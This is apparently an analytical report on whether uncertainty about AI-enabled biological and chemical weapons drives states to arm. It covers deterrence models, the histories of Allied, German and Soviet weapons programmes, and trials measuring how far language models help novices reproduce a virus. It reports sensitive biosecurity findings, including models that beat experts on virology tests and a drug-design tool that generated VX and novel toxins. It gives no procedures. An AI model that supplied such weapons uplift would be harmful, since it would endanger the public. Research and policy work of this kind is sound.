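*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) had already shown that doubt could stabilise relations between states with fixed arsenals. If each state can prove how many weapons it has, a well-armed state does so to discourage attack. A state that stays silent then looks weak, so every state eventually reveals its arsenal, and in almost all circumstances somebody attacks. Before they know how strong they will be, both states would be better off if neither could prove its strength. Baliga and Sjöström's model also lets states decide whether to arm, so secrecy affects how many weapons exist as well as whether anyone attacks.

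Benson and Wen are more sceptical. Their earlier paper, *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (2010), described a "nuclear security dilemma" in which the weak state arms because it expects an attack and the strong state attacks because it expects the weak state to arm. In that model, ambiguity can also lead the strong state to offer concessions for verified disarmament.

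A 2012 paper compared ambiguity with inspections and found that inspections make a strong state more likely to pay another state not to arm, since it can check what it is paying for. In this model, a state that tries to arm always succeeds. The strong state fears only "motivated" states, which value weapons for their own sake, and not "normal" states, which want them only for use in a war.

Inspections can still make an attack more likely, because a visible weapon suggests that its owner is motivated. For example, suppose that 30 per cent of weak states are motivated and that arming lowers a weak state's payoff by 0.2. An attack lowers the strong state's payoff by 0.4 if its rival is armed and by 0.1 if its rival is unarmed. In peacetime, a motivated state with a weapon gains 0.6 and the strong state loses 0.5. The results depend on an armed weak state's net gain from war.

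| | Weapons hidden | Inspections, war gain 0.4 | Inspections, war gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weak state is armed | 30% | 38% | 0% |
| Chance of war | 0% | 19% | 0% |

Secrecy discourages arming better than inspections do only if the gain from war is larger than the cost of arming. Benson and Wen say that inspections lead a normal state to arm because it fears attack, but in their model the strong state never attacks a state that inspectors have found unarmed. A normal state therefore arms only because it expects to gain from fighting. That is an odd assumption for most weak states, especially if Cross and Carus are right that biological weapons have little military use. If the gain from war is smaller than the cost of arming, inspections can stop even motivated states from arming, provided that the threat of attack is credible.

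Benson and Wen examined six combinations of threat and motivation and found deterrence by doubt in only one. They offer India before its 1998 nuclear tests as a possible example, but think the conditions for it exclude many actual cases. Their count does not measure how often each combination occurs in the world. They caution that their results apply to chemical and biological weapons only if those weapons have properties similar to those of nuclear weapons.

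Both models treat a weapon's value in war as fixed, but secrecy can raise it. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) argues that a strong state can benefit from surprise if its opponent thinks it is weak. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2018) shows that the military advantage of fighting an uninformed enemy can exceed the diplomatic advantage of revealing one's strength. This could matter greatly for biological weapons, because an enemy that knows which agent to expect may be able to prepare vaccines or treatments. A hidden weapon might then be worth more in an attack than a visible one, which would weaken the claim that concealment makes arming less attractive.

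A strong state also has options between doing nothing and going to war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, examined limited strikes and cyberattacks that slow a rival's programme. He found that when a state gets better at such operations, its rival may arm more boldly because it expects a limited strike rather than a war. An argument that considers only attacking or holding back leaves out this possibility.

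### Doubt about the technology itself

Baliga and Sjöström did not model AI, so applying their results to it requires inference. In their model, both governments know what the weapon does, what it costs and how often a programme succeeds. They are unsure only whether the weak state has the weapon and what kind of state it is. AI adds the doubt that concerns London, which is about what the technology makes possible. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that several leading AI companies still face this doubt. They recently added restrictions to their systems because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

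Doubt about AI could protect a weak state without any state having to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the strong state's caution depends on real weapons programmes, but fear of what AI might let anyone build could make the strong state cautious even if no programme existed. This is the best argument for ambiguity in the age of AI, though it goes beyond what Baliga and Sjöström proved. The protection would last only as long as the strong state believed that the weapon might exist and might work.

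The same fear could also make the strong state more willing to attack. Suppose AI raises the harm the strong state expects from an armed reckless state from 12 to 40, and the example's other figures stay the same. Under concealment, the chance that the weak state is armed then rises from 20 to 43 per cent, close to the 50 per cent under inspections. Because the strong state has more reason to attack, ordinary states have to arm more often before the risk of meeting a weapon deters it. If AI instead halved the cost of a programme, to about 1.3, ordinary states would always arm, whether or not they could hide.

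The model assumes perfect inspectors, who do not exist for AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons. An inspector might find a laboratory and a computer model without being able to tell whether they could produce a working weapon. Inspections would then leave some doubt, which might preserve some deterrence, but an innocent state that admitted inspectors could still look guilty.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that uncertainty about a rival's AI seems to make war more likely because the two sides cannot agree on their relative strength. Satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity, but they do not show which algorithms run there. The essay's argument is compatible with Baliga and Sjöström's result, since in the example above concealment makes arming less common and attacks more common.

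### More than one suspect

The strong state in the model is already armed, so doubt does not lead it to build anything. But where weak neighbouring states suspect one another, secrecy that discourages a strong state from attacking one of them may also frighten the others into arming.

If five states each had an independent 20 per cent chance of being armed, the chance that at least one had a weapon would be 67 per cent. A neighbour might think each state is probably unarmed and still prepare to face a weapon. The claim that concealment reduces arming therefore does not automatically apply to a region with several suspected states.

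States might want to stay ambiguous anyway. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied two states that invest in military capacity before they bargain. Each has reasons to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, even though this creates a risk of war.

The argument becomes more complicated when a weak state faces several strong ones. A dovish power might prefer that the weak state stay ambiguous and unarmed, while an opportunistic one might demand inspections. A weak state that wanted to reassure the dovish power would also have to consider what it was revealing to the opportunistic one. Baliga and Sjöström left this case for later work.

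### When a treaty makes hints dangerous

In some settings, a state can strengthen deterrence by hinting at its capabilities. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) examined hidden cyber capabilities that a state could use to retaliate. Such a state can't credibly announce its true strength, because if others believed such announcements, every state would claim to be strong. But vague, partly informative signals can reduce the chance of attack more than signals that reveal nothing.

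A party to the BWC or the CWC cannot safely hint that it has a banned weapon, since even a vague hint suggests that it has broken the treaty. In Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism, a state can create doubt without hinting, by refusing inspection and leaving its rival to guess. Under the BWC it has no inspections to refuse, because the treaty has no inspectorate. Benson and Wen add that a state can accept inspections while obscuring what it is doing, as Iraq did before 2003. Deterrence by doubt could therefore work under a treaty, but only if the strong state thought there was a substantial chance of facing such a weapon.

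A successful treaty makes the chance of meeting a weapon small. If ordinary states in the example never armed, the remaining 5 per cent chance would come entirely from reckless ones. With so few weapons left, doubt would no longer deter the strong state, which would attack 62 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if it knew that its rival was unarmed.

Treaties also weaken the case for ambiguity, because a state with a visible weapon faces penalties that a state with a hidden one can escape. Suppose that a state in the example faces an additional penalty, in sanctions and lost standing, if inspectors find its weapon. Any penalty above 1.1, a tenth of the harm from an attack, would remove an ordinary state's reason to arm in full view, whatever the strong state inferred from the weapon. If the ordinary state could hide the weapon and escape the penalty, it would still arm one time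 in three. A state exposed as violating the BWC would face such a penalty, but without inspectors it has a good chance of escaping it.

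## Whether fear of a rival's programme has made states arm

In the models described so far, a suspicious state may arm, attack or hold back, depending on its circumstances. In a few historical cases, researchers can compare what a government believed about a rival's biological or chemical weapons with what the rival was really doing. Showing that the belief caused the government's decision is much harder, because a government that wants a weapon for other reasons may still say that an enemy already has one.

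| State and period | What it believed about a rival | What was true | What it did | Did the belief cause arming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Canada, 1936–45 | Germany might use biological weapons | Hitler had forbidden offensive work | Built weapons for retaliation | Probably, in part |
| United States, 1941–45 | The same | The same | Built a larger programme | In part; advisers already favoured one |
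| Germany, 1941–45 | The Soviet Union had biological weapons | It did | Kept its official ban on offensive work | No |
| Germany, 1943 | The Allies probably knew of nerve agents | They had none in their arsenals | Kept making nerve agents but did not use them | No; the weapons came first |
| Soviet Union, 1945–69 | The Western allies had large biological programmes | They did | Expanded its own | Probably, in part |
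| Soviet Union, from about 1971 | The United States had secretly continued after 1969 | It had not | Built the largest programme in history | Unproven |
| United States and Britain, from 1989 | The Soviet Union was violating the BWC | It was | Protested and did not rearm | No |

### Allied fears of German germ warfare

British officials began studying biological warfare in 1936, two years after the journalist Wickham Steed published documents that seemed to show German agents testing how bacteria spread in the London and Paris underground railways. In Canada, Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, warned from 1937 that an enemy might use disease as a weapon. The bacteriologist Paul Fildes started weapons work in 1940 at Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare station. His group made five million cattle-feed cakes containing anthrax so that Britain could retaliate against German livestock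 if Germany attacked first. In 1944 Britain ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States, but the war ended before any arrived.

Fear of Germany influenced these programmes. Cross and Carus write that the Allies organised them to retaliate if Germany used biological weapons. The fear was largely mistaken. The American weapons specialist Zilinskas (2016) concludes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Germany had no offensive programme and at most a rudimentary defensive one. Cross and Carus write, however, that the SS, the Nazi Party's armed organisation, pursued offensive work against Hitler's explicit orders.

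The American case is less clear. Cross and Carus say that officials used poorly sourced reports of German work to justify a programme, but that the reports did not drive the decision. Citing the historian Barton Bernstein, they point to the influence of scientific advisers who saw a potential new form of warfare. This seems to conflict with their statement that the Allied programmes were a response to feared German use. Both can be true if the advisers' enthusiasm helped to start the American programme and fear of Germany gave it a purpose.

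The advisers could make their case with little information about Germany. In February 1942 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the value of biological warfare would remain debatable until experience settled it. The committee assumed that a nation at war would use any method that seemed advantageous, and concluded that the United States had to study the possibilities from every angle. Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Franklin Roosevelt to prepare, and the programme was under way by 1943.

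This reasoning resembles London's argument about AI. The committee did not know what biological weapons could do, and treated that uncertainty as a reason to work on them. But the United States was already at war and had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which banned using the weapons, and no treaty banned possessing them. A committee that used the same argument today to recommend more than defensive work would be recommending a breach of the BWC.

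Germany had better information about a rival and made the opposite choice. After it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned prisoners who had worked in Soviet military facilities. According to Zilinskas, some of the information was wrong but much was useful, including reports of offensive work at institutes in and around Moscow. Hitler still kept his ban. He may not have seen or believed the reports, so the case is weak evidence of how he weighed the danger. But it does show that being at war with a country that had biological weapons did not automatically lead a government to develop its own.

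### Germany's nerve agents

The German army's interest in nerve agents, which disrupt the nervous system and can kill within minutes, did not depend on a belief that an enemy had them too. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. The army saw its military potential, and a factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, made about 12,000 tonnes of it during the Second World War.

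That belief appeared later. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director and poison gas expert, what the Allies had. Ambros later said he had replied that they could make more of the older gases than Germany could, and that they probably knew about tabun because related chemistry had long been in the scientific literature. By some accounts, German officials also noticed that reports of certain pesticide research had disappeared from American journals and took this as a sign of secret weapons work. The Allies had studied less toxic relatives of the German agents but had no nerve agents in their arsenals. They learned what Germany had when they captured its munitions in 1945.

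Germany never used its nerve agents in battle. Fear of retaliation probably helped to restrain it, but Hitler had reason to fear retaliation even if the Allies had no tabun. Their bombers could have dropped mustard gas on German cities, and the German army relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect from gas. The claim that belief in Allied nerve agents was decisive depends largely on Ambros's account. An American court at Nuremberg convicted him in 1948 of crimes involving slave labour, and he had an interest in being remembered as the man who dissuaded Hitler. If his account is accurate, deterrence by doubt discouraged Germany from using nerve agents but not from producing them, which it did until early 1945.

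### Soviet responses to real rivals

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in about 1928. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy, and says that no other country had such a programme. France had in fact started research in the early 1920s, but neither Leitenberg nor Zilinskas suggests that this prompted the Soviet decision. Soviet leaders had recently seen what disease could do to armies. Typhus infected 20 to 30 million people in Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922 and killed about a tenth of them.

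Rivals became more important after 1945. Zilinskas gives three reasons for the programme's growth in the years that followed:

- Soviet troops overran the headquarters of Unit 731, Japan's main biological weapons unit, and captured scientists who described its work.
- Theodor Rosebury, a scientist from the American wartime programme, published an article and a book that convinced Soviet leaders that biological weapons were useful.
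- Moscow learned of the joint American, British and Canadian programmes.

The Western programmes were real, so the Soviet case is a better example of a state responding to a rival than the Allied fear of Germany. But Zilinskas says only that Soviet leaders "might have been motivated" to match them. Some of the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Rosebury's writings were the main reason for the expansion in the 1950s. If they were right, Moscow was responding more to a new belief about what biological weapons could do than to the discovery that others had them.

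The evidence that states arm to match a rival is more direct for chemical weapons. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general and strategist, told American interviewers in the early 1990s that nuclear weapons had reduced chemical weapons to a secondary role. He said the Soviet Union still could not concede superiority in chemical weapons to the United States, and had matched all the American agents and means of delivery. His account is evidence against the view that states will not compete over weapons they consider unimportant. It may apply less to biological weapons, which are harder for rivals to compare.

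### Did American deception feed the Soviet programme?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme after a review. The National Security Archive, a research institute, has published the review's records. The United States destroyed its weapons over the next few years and let journalists watch. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a new programme based on genetic engineering. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC.

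People who worked in the programme heard repeatedly that they were keeping up with the Americans. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still doing offensive research. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) describes the Soviets as completely convinced that the United States was cheating, because they would have done so in its place.

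What the top leaders believed is less certain. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, because they had access to raw intelligence, but he has no document that shows this. He adds that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win funding from the party leadership. Officials could therefore have based the decision on a claim that some of their colleagues knew to be false.

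American agencies made that claim more believable. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's decision they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that other agencies knew nothing about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Dmitri Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States and passed on false reports.

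Accounts differ on the effect of the American deception, though most draw on the same two historians, Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) makes the strongest claim, reporting that, according to their 2012 history of the programme, the Soviet Union appears at least to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because it falsely believed the United States was doing so. But in the sentence the newspaper quoted from the book, they wrote only that this "may have led" to the expansion of anthrax work. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, suggests that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. American deception was not among the six factors behind the Soviet decision that Zilinskas listed in 2016.

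Leitenberg reports that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because the earliest of these papers dates from about 15 years after the decision on the new Soviet programme. The deception could have had an effect, since its messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were considering the programme.

The deception may have mattered most by weakening sceptics within the Soviet military. According to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the Soviet programme, the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. The American renunciation gave the sceptics another argument, because Washington had publicly judged the weapons to be of little military use. Reports that the renunciation was a sham would have undermined that argument, but no available document confirms that they had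 this effect.

The Soviet Union may have reacted earlier to a real American programme. Garthoff described a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that reviewed evidence of successful American work on chemical and biological weapons and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Zilinskas quotes him as saying that he could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in an archive index. If Garthoff described it correctly, the decree directly links the Soviet decision to prepare to a belief about American work. It seems to have done little for the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Zilinskas describes as stagnant in the late 1960s.

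The FBI and the Army also ran a deception about nerve agents to make Soviet scientists waste time and resources. An American sergeant who pretended to spy for the Soviet Union handed over more than 4,000 documents that mixed real and invented research. The journalist David Wise suggested in *Cassidy's Run* (2000) that the operation may have backfired by helping the Soviet Union develop Novichok, a later family of nerve agents, but this is conjecture.

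### A forecast about genetic engineering

Scientific ambition explains more of the Soviet decision than American deception does. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the party leadership, wanted to rebuild Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because the state suppressed genetics under Stalin and Khrushchev. He reportedly said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use modern biotechnology for weapons. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov could have persuaded officials by telling them that the US Defense Department was likely to do the same. Ovchinnikov's main military ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme, which was under threat.

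The campaign is the closest historical parallel to current fears about AI. Ovchinnikov wrote his memorandum before scientists published the first recombinant DNA experiments, the basis of genetic engineering, in 1972 and 1973. Soviet leaders therefore acted on a forecast of what biology would make possible and a guess that their rival would exploit it. The case supports London's claim that expectations about a new technology can help push a state into arming before anyone has built a weapon with it.

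Fear was not the only motive. The former weapons scientists thought biological weapons were meant for use against survivors of a nuclear war with the United States, and many named China as a target because of its much larger population. Zilinskas concludes that military planners hoped to surprise enemies who had no defence against the weapons. Surprise required secrecy, so the weapons could not also deter an American attack.

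The forecast proved only partly correct. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe considerable success in modifying microbes in the laboratory. But Leitenberg says that in 1990 the Soviet stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains, and that the available delivery systems could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska.

The official Soviet position did not change, although Leitenberg says it seems clear that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also say that the United States had moved the work to universities and companies, which an inspection of military laboratories could not disprove. A government that suspected a rival of using commercial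 AI models for weapons could make the same argument.

### Intelligence errors in both directions

The Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons work and missed the extent of Japan's. The Soviet Union also seems to have known little about the Japanese work. It probably did not learn until after the war that Japanese units had contaminated water sources on the Soviet border in the late 1930s, so it is unlikely to have armed in response to those attacks.

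Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme for much longer. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on it in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value, and in the 1980s as only somewhat better. In 1979 an accident at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk spread anthrax through part of the city and killed at least 68 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the failure to assess the programme accurately the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

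Part of the problem was that the West thought biological weapons were useless. An interviewee told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that many people assumed the Russians would not develop them because the Americans had given them up as ineffective. They were wrong to think the Soviet Union had reached the same conclusion, just as the Soviet Union was wrong to think the United States was also cheating.

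The West learned much more when Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times over the next 14 months to close the programme. The two governments now had strong evidence that a rival had the largest biological weapons programme in history, but neither restarted its own.

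This is good evidence that knowledge of a rival's programme does not by itself make a state arm. It is less useful for judging how weaker or more isolated countries would act, since Britain and the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Knowledge of the Soviet programme did lead the United States to expand its defensive research, including work that others could regard with suspicion. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had created. American officials called the work defensive, but some arms-control specialists thought it came close to breaching the BWC.

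For chemical weapons, the United States may have made the opposite mistake. Zilinskas writes that Soviet deception convinced senior American officials that the Soviet Union was superior. Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, thought the Soviet Union would probably use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. Danilevich said they were only for retaliation. The Soviet Union did have a large arsenal, so any American mistake was more about Soviet intentions than Soviet capability. In 1987 the United States resumed production of chemical weapons after an 18-year pause, and supporters cited the Soviet arsenal. This is a clearer case of arming against a rival than any involving biological weapons after 1969, although the age of the American stockpile was also a reason to produce new weapons.

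### Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia told the UN Security Council that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American support. It claimed, among other things, that scientists were studying how birds and bats could spread disease. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories worked on public health and disease surveillance. The American support came from a programme originally set up to secure weapons and dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union.

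The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then requested a formal consultation under the BWC, and the parties met in Geneva in August and September 2022 without reaching a consensus. In November, after Russia lodged a complaint under Article VI, the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

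Cross and Carus say that most people outside Russia and its allies seem to have rejected the accusations, and that no evidence suggests the accusations led any other country to develop biological weapons. This is a weak test of whether fear makes states arm, because most governments do not seem to have been afraid. The ten abstentions do not show whether those states believed Russia, since a government could doubt the claims and still not want to vote against an investigation.

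It is also unclear whether Russian leaders believed their accusations. Leitenberg says that Moscow made false claims about American biological weapons from 1949 to 1988, most famously during the Korean War. The State Department also says that Russia already had an offensive programme, so Russian weapons work after 2022 would not show that Russia had armed out of fear of Ukraine. Accusations can still help to justify a programme, even if leaders do not believe them. In 2012, Vladimir Putin mentioned future "genetic" weapons in an essay, and his defence minister promised to develop weapons based on new principles. Some Russian commentators then said that Russia had to build such weapons because the United States was doing so. The KGB had made the same argument to Soviet scientists forty years earlier.

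### Reading a small and secret record

Specialists disagree about how many biological weapons programmes there have been. Zilinskas says that Italy and Poland had no offensive programmes when the Second World War began. Cross and Carus refer to programmes in both countries, but cannot tell whether Poland was responding to a suspected Soviet programme or preparing for covert resistance against an occupier. With only about two dozen programmes to compare, a few such disagreements could change any conclusion about how often fear of a rival mattered.

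The best-documented cases are unusual because they come mostly from states that opened their archives, lost a war or collapsed. They include several of the largest programmes, which left more witnesses and records than a small laboratory would. Officials may also have exaggerated the importance of fear in these records, because they could defend a programme more easily by pointing to an enemy than by admitting that an ambitious scientist had persuaded them.

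There appears to be no arms race today, but this is also uncertain. Suppose ten governments have felt threatened by a rival's suspected programme, and none is known to have armed in response. Even if outsiders would have detected any government that armed, the chance that a threatened government would arm could be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If outsiders would detect only half of the governments that armed, the chance could be as high as 52 per cent. The record gives good reason to doubt that fear usually leads to arming, but it does not rule out that it sometimes does.

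Historians could learn much more from the Soviet case, because Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond to both a new technology and a rival they distrusted. But Russia keeps the relevant archives closed and has made it a crime to reveal information about the old offensive programme. The dozen or so former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached its decision. Zilinskas says the officers and officials who ran the programme have spoken publicly only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

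## How far testing can settle what AI adds

When Soviet leaders decided to build weapons based on genetic engineering, nobody could yet test what the technology made possible. Governments worried about AI are in a better position because researchers can give people an AI model and a task, then measure uplift, which is how much better those people do than they could without AI.

London thinks such measurements could remove some of the doubt that he fears will unsettle states. A new science always brings some uncertainty, but he thinks vague claims about AI add more, which scientists could avoid. He wants researchers to make claims precise enough for an experiment to tell them apart, then test them quickly and under controlled conditions, so that a model that merely recalls an answer gets no credit for working it out. He also wants science to reward testing and peer review before publicity,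 and to reduce the conflict of interest when a company both sells an AI system and produces the research on what it can do.

### The early studies and what replaced them

In 2024, when the evidence was reassuring, London cited studies by RAND and OpenAI and a white paper from a US national commission on biotechnology, and concluded that language models offered only marginal advantages over the internet. In OpenAI's study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about biological threats, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it.

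Newer models have overtaken those results. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote a 322-question test on practical problems in virology. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria.

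*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they weren't using the models' full abilities.

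A low score on such a test was good evidence that a model could not help much. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying one out. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far argues that companies can no longer rely on these tests alone and need experiments with people in laboratories.

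### A trial in a working laboratory

Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, ran that trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised on a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

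The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so and five without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 47 were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The result surprised most of the specialists.

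| Share of participants completing the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their predictions were furthest from the result. If the scientists who advise governments also overestimate what beginners can do, governments may have been overestimating the danger from novices, although the survey included only 17 virologists.

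Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI gave no significant advantage on the core tasks, but that the trend was positive. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect of AI could have been anything from lowering the success rate to more than doubling it.

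So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If a government had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that AI doubled the odds and a 70 per cent chance that it had no effect, the absence of a significant difference should lower its estimate of a doubling only to 22 per cent. This assumes that such tests find a significant difference 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If the government had instead thought there was a 30 per cent chance of a tripling, its estimate should fall to 11 per cent. The same result from a trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the feared effect would lower either estimate to 4 per cent.

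Even this imprecise result partly provides what London wanted. A government that can put a rough upper limit on uplift can use it in its calculations, and has less reason to fall back on a rule that ignores probabilities. But the limit of about 2.6 applies to the average effect on novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

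Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running, according to METR, and six months passed between its last session and publication. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide. That would shorten the delay, but governments would still be getting results for models that were no longer the latest.

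### Was the problem skill or advice?

Some readers took the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge was still stopping novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on how participants chose the materials and method for one core task, a step that could be done entirely on a computer before starting work at the bench.

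Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, because the right materials were somewhere on their lists. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29, or 41 per cent, succeeded.

Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told reporters that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. But the skill barrier still looks lower than it did from the original figures.

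Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they think future trials could find greater uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against treating laboratory inexperience as security. Respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey were less worried. After learning the 2025 result, they expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. A new trial could show who is right, at least about novices.

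### AI-designed molecules and viruses

Trials with chatbots mostly measure how well people carry out procedures that scientists already know. They provide little evidence about London's more alarming possibility, that AI could produce something new.

An early warning came in 2022, when researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported using their drug-design software, MegaSyn, to look for toxic molecules instead of medicines. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the result does not show how many of the new molecules would actually be poisonous, stable or possible to manufacture.

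Samuel King and colleagues went further in a 2026 paper in *Science* by building and testing complete genomes that their AI models had designed for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to the journal's summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural bacteriophage, which could be useful in medicine.

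These results make it harder to argue that AI can only repackage what scientists already have, since even a model that recombined patterns from natural genomes could produce a working virus nobody had seen before. Designing a virus that infects people would be a much larger step, and turning one into a reliable weapon would be larger again. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who wrote a commentary on the paper, nevertheless think the ability to compose viral genomes with AI has arrived before the rules needed to guide its use safely.

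### What AI companies declare

The companies that build AI models also publish their own judgements, usually in a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks. In 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its models as having "High" capability in biology under its safety rules, meaning that they might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the first model to receive it could do this. Anthropic and Google took similar precautions that year.

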